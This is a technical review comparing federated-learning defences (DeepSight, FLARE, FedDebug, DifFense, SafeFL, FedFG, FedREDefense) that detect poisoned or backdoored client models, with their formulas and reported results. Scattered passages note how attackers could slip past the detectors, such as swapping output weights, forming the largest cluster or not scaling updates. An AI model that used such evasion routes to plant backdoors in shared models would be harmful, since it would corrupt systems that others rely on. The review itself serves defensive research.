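DeepSight's server feeds M = 20,000 random inputs to a client's model θᵢ and to the global model φ that the client started from. For each class *c*, it divides the client's predicted probability by the global model's and averages the ratios:

$$\mathrm{DDif}_i[c]=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{f_c(x_m;\theta_i)}{f_c(x_m;\phi)}$$

Rieger and colleagues call these averages division differences, or DDifs. Suppose that on one input the global model gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the client's model gives them 0.25, 0.15 and 0.6. The ratios are then 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Raising the third class's bias by ln 6 ≈ 1.79 would produce these ratios, so they are consistent with a client whose data contain many examples of that class.

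The average depends most on inputs for which the global model gave the class a low probability. On a second input, the global model might give 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01. The same change in bias produces ratios of 0.95, 0.95 and 5.7, and the DDifs over both inputs are 0.73, 0.73 and 4.4. The third probability rose by 0.4 on the first input and by only 0.05 on the second, yet the second input contributes almost twice as much to the average. The server repeats the procedure with three sets of random inputs so that one unusual set cannot determine the result.

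DDifs keep the classes separate, so they would expose the two attacks on the logits that FedMID's distance matrices miss. Adding 1,000 to the score for "bird" would send the ratios for all other classes to zero. Swapping the weights for "cat" and "dog" would change the ratios for both classes wherever the global model gave them different probabilities.

### Grouping clients by their training data

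Honest clients with unusual data can also produce unusual DDifs, so Rieger and colleagues use DDifs only to group similar clients, and then judge each group. They also use two measures that the server computes from the output layer's parameters.

One is the cosine distance between two clients' changes to the output biases. The other estimates how common each class was in a client's data. For each class, the server adds up the absolute changes in the bias and weights of that class's output neuron. If the total for class *c* is E_c, the class's share is

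$$\mathrm{NEUP}[c]=\frac{E_c^2}{\sum_j E_j^2}$$

The normalised update energy (NEUP) of an output neuron is the square of its total parameter change, divided by the sum of these squares over all output neurons. Totals of 3, 1 and 1 therefore give shares of 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09. If an attacker multiplies the whole update by ten, the shares stay the same. DDifs can change, because a model with a larger update makes different predictions.

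The server also uses these shares to mark suspicious clients. For each client, it counts the classes whose share exceeds 1% of that client's largest share, or 1/P of the largest share if there are P classes and P is below 100. A backdoor usually involves few labels, so a client that trained heavily on a backdoor tends to have a low count. The server marks a client as suspicious if its count is at most half the median count for that round.

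The server groups clients with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that determines the number of clusters automatically. It clusters them five times: once by cosine distance, once by NEUPs and once for each of the three sets of DDifs. In each clustering, the distance between two clients is 0 if they share a cluster and 1 otherwise. The server averages the three DDif distances, then averages the result with the other two distances. For example, if two clients share a cluster by NEUPs and for two of the three DDif sets, but not by cosine distance, they are (1/3 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.44 apart. The server then runs HDBSCAN on these combined distances to get the final clusters.

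It then rejects every cluster in which at least a third of the clients are suspicious and accepts the rest. An honest client that the server marked as suspicious by mistake can therefore still be accepted if similar clients look normal, and an attacker that the server failed to mark can still be rejected along with other attackers in its cluster. A client is not rejected merely for differing from everyone else. However, an honest client whose data cover only a few classes could still look suspicious in a round where most clients have many.

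Finally, the server clips the accepted updates, shortening any longer than the round's median update, and then averages them. Clipping is meant to limit weakly trained backdoors that pass the filter.

### How much the predictions contribute

Rieger and colleagues tested DeepSight on word prediction with Reddit posts and on detecting malicious network traffic from household devices. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 100% of the time in both tests. With DeepSight, they never succeeded, and the server rejected all the malicious clients and none of the honest ones.

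FoolsGold did equally well on text but failed completely on network traffic, probably because honest devices of the same type send similar updates, which FoolsGold treats as suspicious. FLGuard, an earlier defence that rejects outliers, clips the rest and adds noise, also stopped both attacks. But about 80% of the clients it rejected in the text test were honest.

On CIFAR-10, attack success also fell from 100% to 0%, but the filter seems to have rejected no clients. Attackers made up 20% of all clients and 20% of those the server accepted. Clipping, which does not involve running any model, must therefore have stopped the attack.

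The evidence on DDifs is mixed. Rieger and colleagues also tested each clustering on its own, treating the largest cluster as honest and everyone else as malicious, in twenty settings with different devices, attack strengths and training schedules. Clustering by DDifs caught no attackers in four settings, including both that used text. Clustering by NEUPs, a parameter measure, caught every attacker in all twenty.

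This comparison is a little unfair to DDifs, which grouped the attackers correctly. Honest Reddit users write about such different things that their models scattered, while the attackers' models resembled one another and formed the largest cluster, so the simple rule treated them as the honest majority. The full method would have benefited from that grouping. But the other measures succeeded under the same rule, so DeepSight's good results are weak evidence that comparing predictions on random inputs is what stops backdoors.

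### Vectors from the last hidden layer

A network's last hidden layer produces the vector from which the output layer computes class scores. This vector holds more detail than the predictions and leaves out the generic features of the early layers. In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced FLARE, which compares these vectors. They published an extended version with more experiments in 2025.

FLARE uses real images rather than synthetic inputs. The server needs about ten, all from one class, which a trusted client could supply. It trains the initial global model on these images and feeds them to each client's model in every round. This gives client *i* a set Rᵢ of *m* = 10 vectors, each with 128 numbers in the experiments on small images.

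To compare two clients, the server estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of whether two samples come from the same distribution. It relies on a Gaussian kernel, which scores the similarity of two vectors:

$$k(a,b)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart, and the width *h* determines how quickly. A standard estimate of the MMD is the average similarity within each set, minus twice the average similarity between the sets:

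$$\mathrm{MMD}(R_i,R_j)=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\left[\sum_{\substack{a,b\in R_i\\a\neq b}}k(a,b)+\sum_{\substack{a,b\in R_j\\a\neq b}}k(a,b)\right]-\frac{2}{m^2}\sum_{a\in R_i}\sum_{b\in R_j}k(a,b)$$

If vectors have an average similarity of 0.8 both within each set and between the sets, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.6 = 0. If the average between the sets is 0.3 instead, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1. The result estimates the square of the MMD rather than the MMD itself, and the formula in the *FLARE* paper divides the last sum by m(m − 1) instead of m². Neither difference matters much, because the server only ranks the values.

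MMD suits small samples because it requires no assumptions about the shape of the distributions. Unlike FedMID, it ignores which image produced each vector, so the MMD stays the same if a model swaps its vectors for two of the images. This matters little when all the images belong to one class, but it would matter more with more varied images. MMD also compares the vectors unit by unit, so it detects shifts and rotations that FedMID's distances ignore. However, it may raise a false alarm if a client's hidden units change order, which seldom happens in ordinary federated averaging.

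### Turning distances into trust

FedMID guards against colluding attackers by taking the median of each client's distances. FLARE counts neighbours for the same purpose. The server lists each client's nearest neighbours, up to half the number of clients in the round, and counts how many lists each client appears on. If client *i* appears on *nᵢ* lists, its trust score is

$$S_i=\frac{e^{n_i}}{\sum_j e^{n_j}}$$

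The scores add up to 1, and the server uses them as weights when it averages the updates.

Suppose a round has six honest clients and four attackers, whose identical models are far from the honest clients' models. Each list has five names. An honest client lists the other five honest clients, while an attacker lists its three accomplices and two honest clients. Each attacker appears on three lists and each honest client on at least five. Because the weighting formula is exponential, the four attackers together get less than 3% of the weight. If five of the ten clients were attackers, clients in each group would mostly list one another, and the method could no longer tell the groups apart.

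The formula also gives honest clients very different weights. A client that appears on eight lists gets e⁴ ≈ 55 times the weight of one that appears on four, so FLARE may learn from only a few popular clients in each round. This could explain why its accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack was 67.0%, compared with 69.6% for FedAvg. Adjusting the formula's temperature would even out the weights, but Wang and colleagues set it to 1.

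### FLARE's results

Wang and colleagues tested FLARE against backdoor attackers who train their models to stay close to the average honest update. These are the attack success rates for a version of the attack aimed at the coordinate-wise median:

| Dataset | FedAvg | Median | FLTrust | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 58.3% | 78.3% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.7% | 85.0% | 20.3% | 0% |
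| Kather (colorectal tissue) | 91.7% | 78.3% | 7.2% | 0% |

FLARE also reduced attack success to 0% on all three datasets when the attack targeted Krum. A hidden layer can evidently reveal an attacker whose parameters look normal. But these were easy conditions for a detector, with one attacker among ten clients and data split evenly.

FLARE also did well against untargeted attacks, with three attackers among ten clients. On the tissue images, one such attack reduced accuracy to 18.0% with FedAvg and 10.9% with FLTrust. With FLARE, accuracy was 77.5%, about the same as with no attack. FLARE also worked on census records, where the model predicts a person's income. A backdoor attack succeeded in 12 of 20 rounds without a defence and in none with FLARE.

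Object detectors such as YOLO don't have a comparable last hidden layer, so in a test on vehicle photographs the server used the last layer of the part that extracts image features. Three of the ten clients trained the detector to mistake marked civilian cars for military ones. FLARE prevented the mistake in the examples Wang and colleagues show, but they show only four.

The evidence on non-IID data is limited to one test, on Fashion-MNIST, in which the two backdoor attacks succeeded 1.6% and 5.0% of the time. Every client in that test had images from at least eight of the ten classes, so the data was split much less unevenly than in the cases that caused trouble for CrowdGuard.

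FLARE began to fail when about 30% of the clients were malicious, well short of half. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the random selection of clients. If 15 of 50 clients are malicious and the server draws ten, at least half of those ten will be malicious in about one round in eight. The explanation is plausible, although the paper gives the number of clients in this test as 20 in one place and 50 in another.

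### What the theory covers

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to look at the last hidden layer. Let *r* be the layer's vector for an input, Ω the weights of the output layer, and *q* the resulting class probabilities. They prove that for two inputs,

$$\|q_1-q_2\|\le\|\Omega\|\,\|r_1-r_2\|$$

so inputs with similar vectors get similar predictions. They then apply the idea to one input in two clients' models, arguing that both clients have almost the same Ω because they started from the same global model. Without that assumption, the bound needs another term:

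$$\|q_1-q_2\|\le\|\Omega_1\|\,\|r_1-r_2\|+\|\Omega_1-\Omega_2\|\,\|r_2\|$$

The additional term matters because an attacker can choose Ω freely. An attacker who trains honestly and then swaps the output weights for "cat" and "dog" leaves every hidden vector unchanged. FLARE would give this client the same trust score as an honest one, while DeepSight's ratios would show the change. A server could cover both cases with little extra computation by comparing the predictions as well, since it has already run the models.

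The bound is also of little help with backdoors. It implies that models with very different predictions have different vectors, but a backdoored model makes normal predictions on clean images, so its vectors for those images need not differ from honest ones. The evidence that they do differ is experimental. Wang and colleagues took nine honest clients and one backdoored model and plotted their vectors for each of three tissue images. For every image, the honest vectors lay close together and the backdoored model's vector lay apart from them. This is encouraging because none of the images contained a trigger, but an attacker might be able to train a backdoored model that doesn't show this difference.

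### Which neurons are active

*FedDebug* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) is aimed at mistakes more than attacks. In its example, hospitals train a model on chest X-rays, and inexperienced staff at one hospital have mislabelled the images. The developer notices that training has gone wrong and wants to find the hospital responsible. The method borrows from differential testing, in which software engineers give the same input to several programs that should behave alike and investigate any that disagree.

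The server generates random images and keeps up to ten of them. It keeps an image only if several clients, five by default, predict the same class for it and that group has not agreed on an earlier image. The kept images therefore divide the clients in different ways.

For each image, the server lists every client's active neurons, meaning those with a value above 0.003. It then leaves out one client at a time and counts the neurons that are active in all the remaining models. The client whose absence leaves the largest overlap is the faulty one. Suppose four clients have these active neurons:

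| Client | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 5, 6 |

Without client 4, the other clients share active neurons 1, 2 and 3. If the server leaves out any other client instead, the rest share only neuron 1, so it picks client 4.

Recording only whether a neuron is active discards a lot of information. In the six-weight example, networks A and C differ only in an output weight, so they have the same active hidden units on every input. A server that compared only those units would never detect C. The threshold for counting a neuron as active also matters. Raising it from 0.003 to 0.5 reduced the average accuracy from 100% to 73.5% in one set of experiments with five faulty clients.

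The procedure always identifies a client as faulty, even if every client is honest. To find several faulty clients, the server removes the one it identified and repeats the search, but Gill and colleagues give no rule for when to stop. This is reasonable in a debugging tool, which a developer uses after noticing a problem. A server that ran the procedure automatically in every round would need another test to decide whether anything was wrong.

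Gill and colleagues created faulty clients by giving all their training images wrong labels. FedDebug always identified a single faulty client among 10, 30 or 50 clients, in 36 settings with different networks and datasets. With two to seven faulty clients, its accuracy averaged 90.3% but varied widely between networks. For ResNet-50 with 50 clients, accuracy was between 50% and 80%, while for DenseNet-121 it never fell below 95.7%. Gill and colleagues suggest that clients with less data learn weaker features, which makes their models harder to compare.

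Clients with partly mislabelled data were also harder to detect. When 40% of a client's labels were wrong, FedDebug found the client about 58% of the time with DenseNet and 87.5% with ResNet. Such a client does little harm to the global model, so missing it may not matter much to a developer.

These results support using random images to detect clients that have learned something badly wrong. They don't extend to backdoors, which Gill and colleagues did not test. Their non-IID clients differed in how much data they had, but each had a random mix of classes, so we can learn little from the tests about honest clients with unusual data.

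### Altering inputs until the models disagree

FedDebug selects useful inputs from a random pool. A server can also alter an input step by step to make the models disagree more. Kim, Chen and Koushanfar (2022), in *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection*, do this in a method called DifFense. It starts from about 20 real images, and for each class the server repeats these steps 20 times:

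1. It runs every client's model on the images of that class and averages each model's predicted probabilities.
2. It reduces these averages to two numbers per client and divides the clients into two groups with *k*-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
3. It changes the pixels slightly in the direction that moves the centres of the two groups farther apart.

Changing the pixels to make the models disagree addresses a weakness of random noise, which practically never resembles a trigger. If one model has a backdoor and the others do not, these changes might also move the images towards something that activates the backdoor. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the attacker's model gave the altered images an abnormally high probability of belonging to the attacker's chosen class.

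*K*-means always finds two groups, even when every client is honest, so the server needs to decide whether the smaller group is far enough away to reject. Each client in the larger group gets a score of twice the group's standard deviation. Each client in the smaller group gets the distance between the two centres. The server averages a client's scores over the classes and measures how far the result is from the median client's. Let qᵢ be this deviation and d₁ the median of all the deviations. Clients with a deviation of at most d₁ pass. For the rest, the server computes

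$$d_2=(1-f)\,d_1+f\,\tilde q$$

where *f* is the fraction of clients with deviations above d₁ and q̃ is the median of those larger deviations. It rejects a client if qᵢ/d₂ is greater than 3.

Under this rule, if the same clients form the smaller group for every class, everyone in the larger group has the same score and d₁ is zero. The clients in the smaller group all have the same deviation *q*, so d₂ = *fq* and the ratio is 1/*f*. Kim and colleagues wanted a small group to look more suspicious than a large one, but here the distance cancels out and only the group's size affects the ratio. With ten clients in total, a smaller group of one gets a ratio of 10 and a group of three gets 3.3, so the server rejects them, but a group of four gets 2.5 and passes, however strangely its models behave.

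Their tests did not reach this limit. They used 50 clients, drew ten per round and included at most three attackers. The attackers trained the model to label cars with certain features, such as racing stripes, as aeroplanes. With three attackers, attack success on CIFAR-10 averaged 1.9% over training. After the model reached 85% accuracy, attack success peaked at 15.5%, compared with 96.8% for the coordinate-wise median and 98.8% for Multi-Krum. DifFense rejected every malicious update and fewer than 7% of honest ones. But the attackers multiplied their updates by up to ten, which probably made their models' predictions easier to tell apart.

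The outlier rule made a large difference in these tests. The server missed every attacker with a more conventional rule that uses separate median deviations above and below the median. With an ordinary median deviation, it caught them all but rejected 23% of honest updates. Kim and colleagues did not test the unaltered images, so it is unclear how much altering them helped.

DifFense needs very little real data. In one test, 20 images from a single class were enough. Kim and colleagues also say the server needs only the models' outputs, not their parameters. But moving the pixels in the right direction requires gradients, which a server normally computes from the parameters. Without the parameters, it would have to estimate the gradients by making many small changes to each image and rerunning the models.

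### The methods side by side

These methods are difficult to rank because their tests compare them mainly with parameter-based defences and never with one another. There is stronger evidence that DeepSight and FLARE work against backdoors, but DeepSight relies on parameter measures and FLARE on real images. FedDebug is the most similar to FedMID in that it uses only random inputs and the models' responses to them, but no client in its tests tried to evade detection.

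| Method | Inputs | What the server reads | How it compares clients | How it decides | Real data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedMID | Gaussian noise | All hidden layers and logits | Differences between distance matrices | Median distance to other clients, converted to a weight | None |
| DeepSight | 20,000 random inputs, three times | Class probabilities, plus output-layer parameters | Ratios to the global model, NEUPs and cosine distance | Rejects clusters with at least a third suspicious, then clips | None |
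| FLARE | About ten real images of one class | Last hidden layer | Maximum mean discrepancy | Counts appearances on nearest-neighbour lists and converts them to weights | At least seven images in its tests |
| FedDebug | Up to ten selected random images | Active neurons | Number of active neurons in common | Names the client whose removal leaves the largest overlap | None |
| DifFense | Real images altered to increase disagreement | Class probabilities | Distance between two groups of clients | Rejects outliers by median deviation | About 20 images |

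## Building synthetic inputs from the models themselves

Noise has no correct label, so a server that tests clients' models on noise can only compare their outputs. With labelled inputs, it could also measure each model's accuracy. Several defences build such inputs from the models the server already holds, without asking clients for data.

### Early generators

The first of these defences used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that turns noise into images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. *Federated Learning* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, describes PDGAN, which reconstructs training samples from the parameters that clients send and measures each client's accuracy on them. The server then drops any client whose accuracy falls below a set level. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated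 Learning* (2021) points out that the server has to keep retraining a GAN because the data distribution drifts over the rounds.

GAN-Filter also generates test data on the server, but uses the current global model to guide the generator towards convincing examples of each class. Wang, Pan and Yao (2026), in *FedFG*, object that this works only if nobody has poisoned the global model yet. Their experiments, described below, suggest they are right.

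### How SafeFL builds its examples

SafeFL, Dou and colleagues' method, builds its synthetic inputs without a generator. It borrows from dataset condensation, which compresses a large training set into a few artificial examples that have nearly the same effect on a network during training. The server has no access to the clients' data, so it searches for examples that would have changed the global model in the same way as the clients' training did.

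The server stores the global models from the first 25 rounds, or the first 30 for two of the five datasets in the tests. It then creates 100 artificial images with labels and repeats these steps at least 5,000 times:

1. It picks a stored model φᵃ at random, along with the model φᵃ⁺ᵏ from *k* = 15 rounds later.
2. Starting from φᵃ, it trains a network for *k* steps on the artificial examples.
3. It measures the squared distance between the result and φᵃ⁺ᵏ.
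4. It adjusts the images and their labels by gradient descent to reduce that distance.

If X holds the images and Y the labels, the objective is

$$\min_{X,Y}\ \big\|\hat\phi-\phi^{a+k}\big\|^2,\qquad \hat\phi=\mathrm{Train}(\phi^{a};\,X,\,Y,\,k)$$

A model with one parameter illustrates how a sequence of stored models can determine an artificial example. Suppose the model outputs *wx*, its loss on an example (*x*, *y*) is ½(*wx* − *y*)², and the learning rate is 0.5. One training step then changes *w* to *w* − 0.5(*wx* − *y*)*x*. Suppose also that the stored models are *w* = 0, 1 and 1.5, and that the server matches one step at a time. A single artificial example that moves *w* from 0 to 1 must satisfy *xy* = 2, which leaves many possibilities. If the same example must also move *w* from 1 to 1.5, then *x*² = 1, so the example is (1, 2) or the equivalent (−1, −2).

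The loss on this example is zero at *w* = 2, a value that training was approaching but that none of the stored models had reached. In a later round, an honest client might send *w* = 1.9, with a loss of 0.005, while an attacker might send *w* = −1, with a loss of 4.5. The example exposes the attacker even if no client ever had the data point (1, 2). Dou and colleagues likewise say that their artificial images need not resemble the clients' data, as long as honest and malicious models perform differently on them.

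In a real network, the same 100 examples have to reproduce the changes in all the parameters from ten or more starting points, so the match will normally be approximate. SafeFL also builds the examples only once, and on CIFAR-10 it does so from less than the first 2% of the 1,500 training rounds. They seem to remain useful, since the malicious models' losses are still clearly higher in Dou and colleagues' plot for round 750.

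### Two ways to reject clients

Once the server has the examples, it computes each client's loss on them in every round. Dou and colleagues propose two rules for using the losses.

SafeFL-ML, for "median loss", rejects every client whose loss is above the median and weights the others by the inverse of their losses. As printed, the formula divides by the sum of the inverse losses of all clients, including rejected ones, but the sum should presumably cover only the accepted clients. With losses of 1, 1, 2 and 2, the printed formula would give the two accepted clients a weight of one third each. Since the server averages whole models, this would shrink every parameter of the global model by about a third.

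SafeFL-CL ("cluster loss") groups the losses with mean shift, a clustering algorithm that determines the number of clusters itself, and keeps the clients in the largest cluster. If all clients have similar losses, it can accept them all, whereas the median rule would reject half. It can also reject a client with a suspiciously low loss.

### SafeFL's results

Dou and colleagues tested SafeFL on CIFAR-10, on MNIST and FEMNIST (handwritten characters), and on STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (photographs). They used 100 to 400 clients, 30% of them malicious, and all clients took part in every round.

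In the untargeted Trim attack, malicious clients choose their parameters to mislead defences such as the coordinate-wise median. In the Scaling attack, they train a backdoor and multiply their updates by a factor. The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) also multiplies updates, but splits the trigger into four parts, each used by a different group of malicious clients. In two mixed attacks, half of the malicious clients use DBA and the rest use Trim or Scaling. The table gives the share of clients that each defence classified correctly on CIFAR-10. The baseline FLDetector predicts each client's model from earlier rounds and looks for clients whose models differ from the predictions.

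| Attack | SafeFL-CL | SafeFL-ML | DeepSight | FLTrust | FLDetector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | 100% | 90% | 88% | 85% | 96% |
| Scaling | 100% | 91% | 88% | 75% | 100% |
| DBA | 100% | 94% | 88% | 80% | 89% |
| Trim and DBA | 96% | 91% | 75% | 88% | 87% |
| Scaling and DBA | 98% | 95% | 86% | 76% | 69% |

A defence that accepted every client would score 70% here, so a score of 75% is poor. SafeFL-CL scored at least 94% against these attacks on all five datasets. DeepSight was designed to detect backdoors, so its result on Trim is not a fair test, but SafeFL-CL also beat it on backdoor attacks. Under the Scaling attack, the final global model had an attack success rate of 3% with SafeFL-CL and 17% with DeepSight.

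When each client had images of only three classes, SafeFL-CL scored between 96% and 99% against the same five attacks, compared with 78% to 87% for DeepSight. SafeFL-CL scored 92% against Trim and 100% against Scaling and DBA when the server drew only 20% of the clients in each round.

The number of artificial examples matters much more in SafeFL-CL than the number of noise images does in FedMID. Against the mixture of Trim and DBA attacks, SafeFL-CL scored 72% with ten examples, hardly better than accepting every client, and 98% with 150.

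Some of the published figures, however, cannot be right. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, SafeFL-ML rejects 50 clients, including at least 20 honest ones, so it can classify at most 80% correctly. But its scores in the table above are all at least 90%. With no attackers, the median rule should wrongly reject about half of the clients, yet the reported score is 94%. Dou and colleagues say the rule marks half of the clients as suspicious in each round, so the experiments must have used a different rule or a different way of counting.

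The paper also appears to have swapped its two error rates, the share of honest clients rejected and the share of attackers missed. In one test on STL-10, it reports that FLDetector rejected every honest client, caught every attacker and classified 70% of clients correctly. Rejecting every client would give an accuracy of only 30%, whereas accepting every client would give the reported 70%. Swapping the labels also makes the other figures consistent. If the rates are swapped back, SafeFL-CL caught every attacker on CIFAR-10 in the five tests above and rejected at most 6% of honest clients. For the mixture of Trim and DBA, DeepSight missed 45% of attackers and rejected 16% of honest clients, whereas Dou and colleagues interpret the 45% as the share of honest clients rejected.

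### Can a synthetic loss reveal a backdoor?

It is unclear why SafeFL would detect backdoors. Examples built from clean models will not contain the trigger, so a backdoored model's loss on them should be about as low as that of an honest client's model.

In the Scaling and DBA attacks, though, the attackers multiply their updates, which can push a model far enough from the others to harm its performance on ordinary inputs. The higher loss may reflect that damage instead of the backdoor. An attacker who accepts a slower attack could skip the multiplication.

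Dou and colleagues also tested three more advanced backdoors. SafeFL-CL classified 96% of clients correctly under Neurotoxin, 98% under an "irreversible" backdoor and 100% under a clean-label attack, which poisons images without changing their labels. DeepSight scored between 82% and 88%. If these attackers did not enlarge their updates, these results would be much better evidence that a synthetic loss can reveal a backdoor without the trigger.

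### Generating hidden outputs

FedFG generates hidden outputs instead of images. Wang and colleagues designed it for privacy as well as security, so clients never send a complete model. Each client divides its network into an extractor, which turns an image into a hidden output, and a classifier, which turns the hidden output into class scores. In the experiments, the extractor is the first two layers of LeNet-5, a small image-classification network, and the classifier is the last three. The client keeps the extractor and sends the classifier and a generator that imitates the extractor's hidden outputs for each class.

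The generator learns by flow matching. For each training image, the client takes the real hidden output h₁ and a random vector h₀, and picks a time *t* between 0 and 1. The point on the straight line between the two vectors is

$$h_t=t\,h_1+(1-t)\,h_0$$

possibly with a little added noise. The generator *v* learns to predict the direction of travel from this point, given the time and the image's class *y*, by reducing

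$$\big\|v(h_t,t,y)-(h_1-h_0)\big\|^2$$

The generator produces a new hidden output for the class "dog" by starting from a random vector and following the predicted directions in small steps from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1.

The server averages the clients' generators and uses the averaged generator to produce hidden outputs for randomly chosen classes. It feeds the same hidden outputs to every client's classifier, then gives each client two scores.

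The accuracy score sᵢ is the share of probes for which the classifier predicts the class that the generator was meant to produce. The server divides sᵢ by the sum of all N clients' scores and rejects the client if the result is below 1/(2N), which means that its accuracy is less than half the average.

The outlier score compares the clients' predictions with one another. If *p* and *q* are the class probabilities that two clients give for the same probe, their Hellinger distance is

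$$d_H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\big\|\sqrt p-\sqrt q\big\|$$

where the square roots apply to each probability separately. The distance is 0 for identical predictions and 1 when the two clients give no probability to the same class. Client *i*'s outlier score oᵢ is its average distance to the other clients over all probes. The server rejects the client if

$$o_i>m+3\times1.4826\times\operatorname*{median}_j|o_j-m|$$

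where *m* is the median outlier score. For scores that follow a bell curve, the factor 1.4826 makes the median deviation equal to the standard deviation, so the cut-off is three standard deviations above the median.

Suppose seven honest clients have outlier scores of 0.10, 0.11, 0.11, 0.12, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14, and three attackers have 0.40, 0.42 and 0.45. The median is 0.125 and the median deviation is 0.015, so the cut-off is about 0.19 and the server rejects all three attackers. If only the last score changed, from 0.45 to 0.9, the cut-off would stay the same. An attacker therefore can't easily submit one badly broken model to hide the others, as it could against FedMID's min-max scaling.

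Finally, the server averages the remaining clients' classifiers and generators, weighting them by accuracy.

### Scoring against labels or against other clients

FedFG's two scores can catch different attackers. Suppose a probe's correct class is the first of three, and two clients predict (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Both predictions are correct and have the same cross-entropy loss of about 0.69, because this loss depends only on the probability of the correct class. But the Hellinger distance between them is 0.32. A score based on labels would miss an attacker who swapped the probabilities of the two wrong classes, while a comparison between clients could catch the attacker.

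Comparing clients' outputs with each other can also work when the synthetic inputs are poor, as the experiments with noise show. Checking outputs against labels works only if the inputs really belong to their labeled classes. If a faulty generator produces "dogs" that look like cats, honest clients' models will classify them as cats and be marked wrong.

However, the comparison depends on an honest majority. FedFG averages distances instead of taking their median, which makes it more vulnerable to attackers who send similar models. In the earlier example of ten clients with four identical attackers, the attackers had a lower average distance than the honest clients. FedFG's outlier test would let them through, and only the accuracy test could stop them.

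With labels, the server could in principle identify attackers even when they are the majority, because it can check each model's predictions without comparing them to other models'. But it still has to decide how much error to tolerate, and honest models also make many errors early in training. PDGAN uses a fixed threshold, which avoids comparing clients but has to suit every round. SafeFL and FedFG set their thresholds relative to the other clients' scores, so they still depend partly on most clients being honest. For instance, SafeFL-CL would keep the attackers if they formed the largest cluster of losses.

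### What FedFG achieved

Wang and colleagues tested FedFG with ten clients on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using three untargeted attacks. In sign flipping, attackers reverse the direction of their updates. In inner product manipulation, they choose updates that turn the average away from the direction of honest training. In the third attack, MPAF, they pull the global model towards an inaccurate one and enlarge their updates to increase the damage. The attacks began in round 20 of 100. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with evenly split data and three attackers:

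| Method | Sign flipping | Inner product manipulation | MPAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 9.6% | 10.3% | 10.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 28.4% | 50.3% | 48.7% |
| GAN-Filter | 51.5% | 31.4% | 10.6% |
| FedFG | 52.3% | 56.3% | 55.7% |

Of the four, only FedFG withstood all three attacks. With uneven data (β = 0.5), its accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 48% and 53% under every attack, whether there were one, two or three attackers. On MNIST, GAN-Filter was more accurate than FedFG (91.8% versus 90.2%) in one test with uneven data and two sign-flipping attackers.

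Small differences in accuracy probably mean little. For example, FedFG's accuracy under inner product manipulation was higher with three attackers than with one (56.3% against 54.6%), which is unlikely to be a real effect. Part of FedFG's gain in accuracy could also come from its use of personal extractors rather than from detection. The server never receives an extractor, so there is no complete global model, and each client combines the shared classifier with an extractor it trained on its own data.

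On Fashion-MNIST, FedFG lost little accuracy even when half of the clients were malicious. Comparing clients with each other can't reveal which of two equal groups is honest, so FedFG probably relied largely on the accuracy score in that case.

Wang and colleagues did not test FedFG against backdoors. It could have particular trouble detecting them because the server never sees the extractor. FedFG's generated hidden outputs imitate the ones that clients' ordinary images produce. A classifier could behave normally on these imitations but still respond to an unusual hidden output produced by a trigger.

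### A theorem that assumes detection works

Wang and colleagues also prove that FedFG's training converges, in the sense that the average squared gradient of the honest clients' weighted objective becomes small. The proof assumes that in each round the server identifies the exact set of honest clients with probability at least 1 − δ, so it is not evidence that the detection works.

The assumption is also stricter than it looks. Let R be the number of rounds, Q the number of local training steps per round and η the learning rate. The bound contains a term for failed detection, which is a constant *C* times

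$$\frac{R\,\delta}{R\,\eta\,Q}=\frac{\delta}{\eta\,Q}$$

Wang and colleagues choose a learning rate proportional to 1/√(QR) to make the other terms shrink. The failure term is then proportional to δ√(R/Q), so it grows with the number of rounds if δ, the chance of failure, stays fixed. For the bound to approach zero, δ has to fall faster than 1/√R.

The server also fails, by this definition, if it rejects a single honest client. If ten honest clients have independent outlier scores that follow a bell curve, and the cut-off is three standard deviations above the centre, the server would reject at least one of them in about 1.3% of rounds. This would do little harm in practice, but it means δ does not naturally go to zero even when there are no attackers.

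### Could this update have come from training?

*FedREDefense* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) also uses dataset condensation, but to test whether a client's update could have come from real training. The server tries to find a few artificial examples that reproduce the update. If it fails, the client probably constructed the update by some other means.

For each client, the server keeps ten artificial examples. Starting from the current global model, it trains on them for five steps and compares the resulting update Δ̂ᵢ with the one that the client sent:

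$$e_i=\frac{\|\hat\Delta_i-\Delta_i\|^2}{\|\Delta_i\|^2}$$

The server adjusts the examples and the learning rate to minimize this error. For instance, if the client's update is (3, 4) and the server can produce (3, 3), the error is 1/25 = 0.04. Predicting no change would give an error of 1. Honest clients' errors were usually between 0 and 0.3, while attackers' errors were between 0.7 and 1. The server therefore expels any client with an error above 0.6.

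This is a parameter method, since the server never compares the outputs of the clients' models. It evaluates each client separately, so it needs neither an honest majority nor similar data across clients. Xie and colleagues tested seven attacks on three image datasets, with 28 attackers among 100 clients and very uneven data (β = 0.1). FedREDefense caught every attacker and rejected no honest client. It did equally well on CIFAR-10 with 72 attackers.

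Dou and colleagues got much worse results when they used FedREDefense as a baseline. On CIFAR-10, it classified 87% of clients correctly under the Scaling attack and 75% under DBA, compared with 100% under both in the original tests. Unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the drop, because Fang is an author of both papers. The later tests used a ResNet-20 instead of a network with two convolutional layers, and ten artificial examples may not be enough to reproduce updates to the deeper network.

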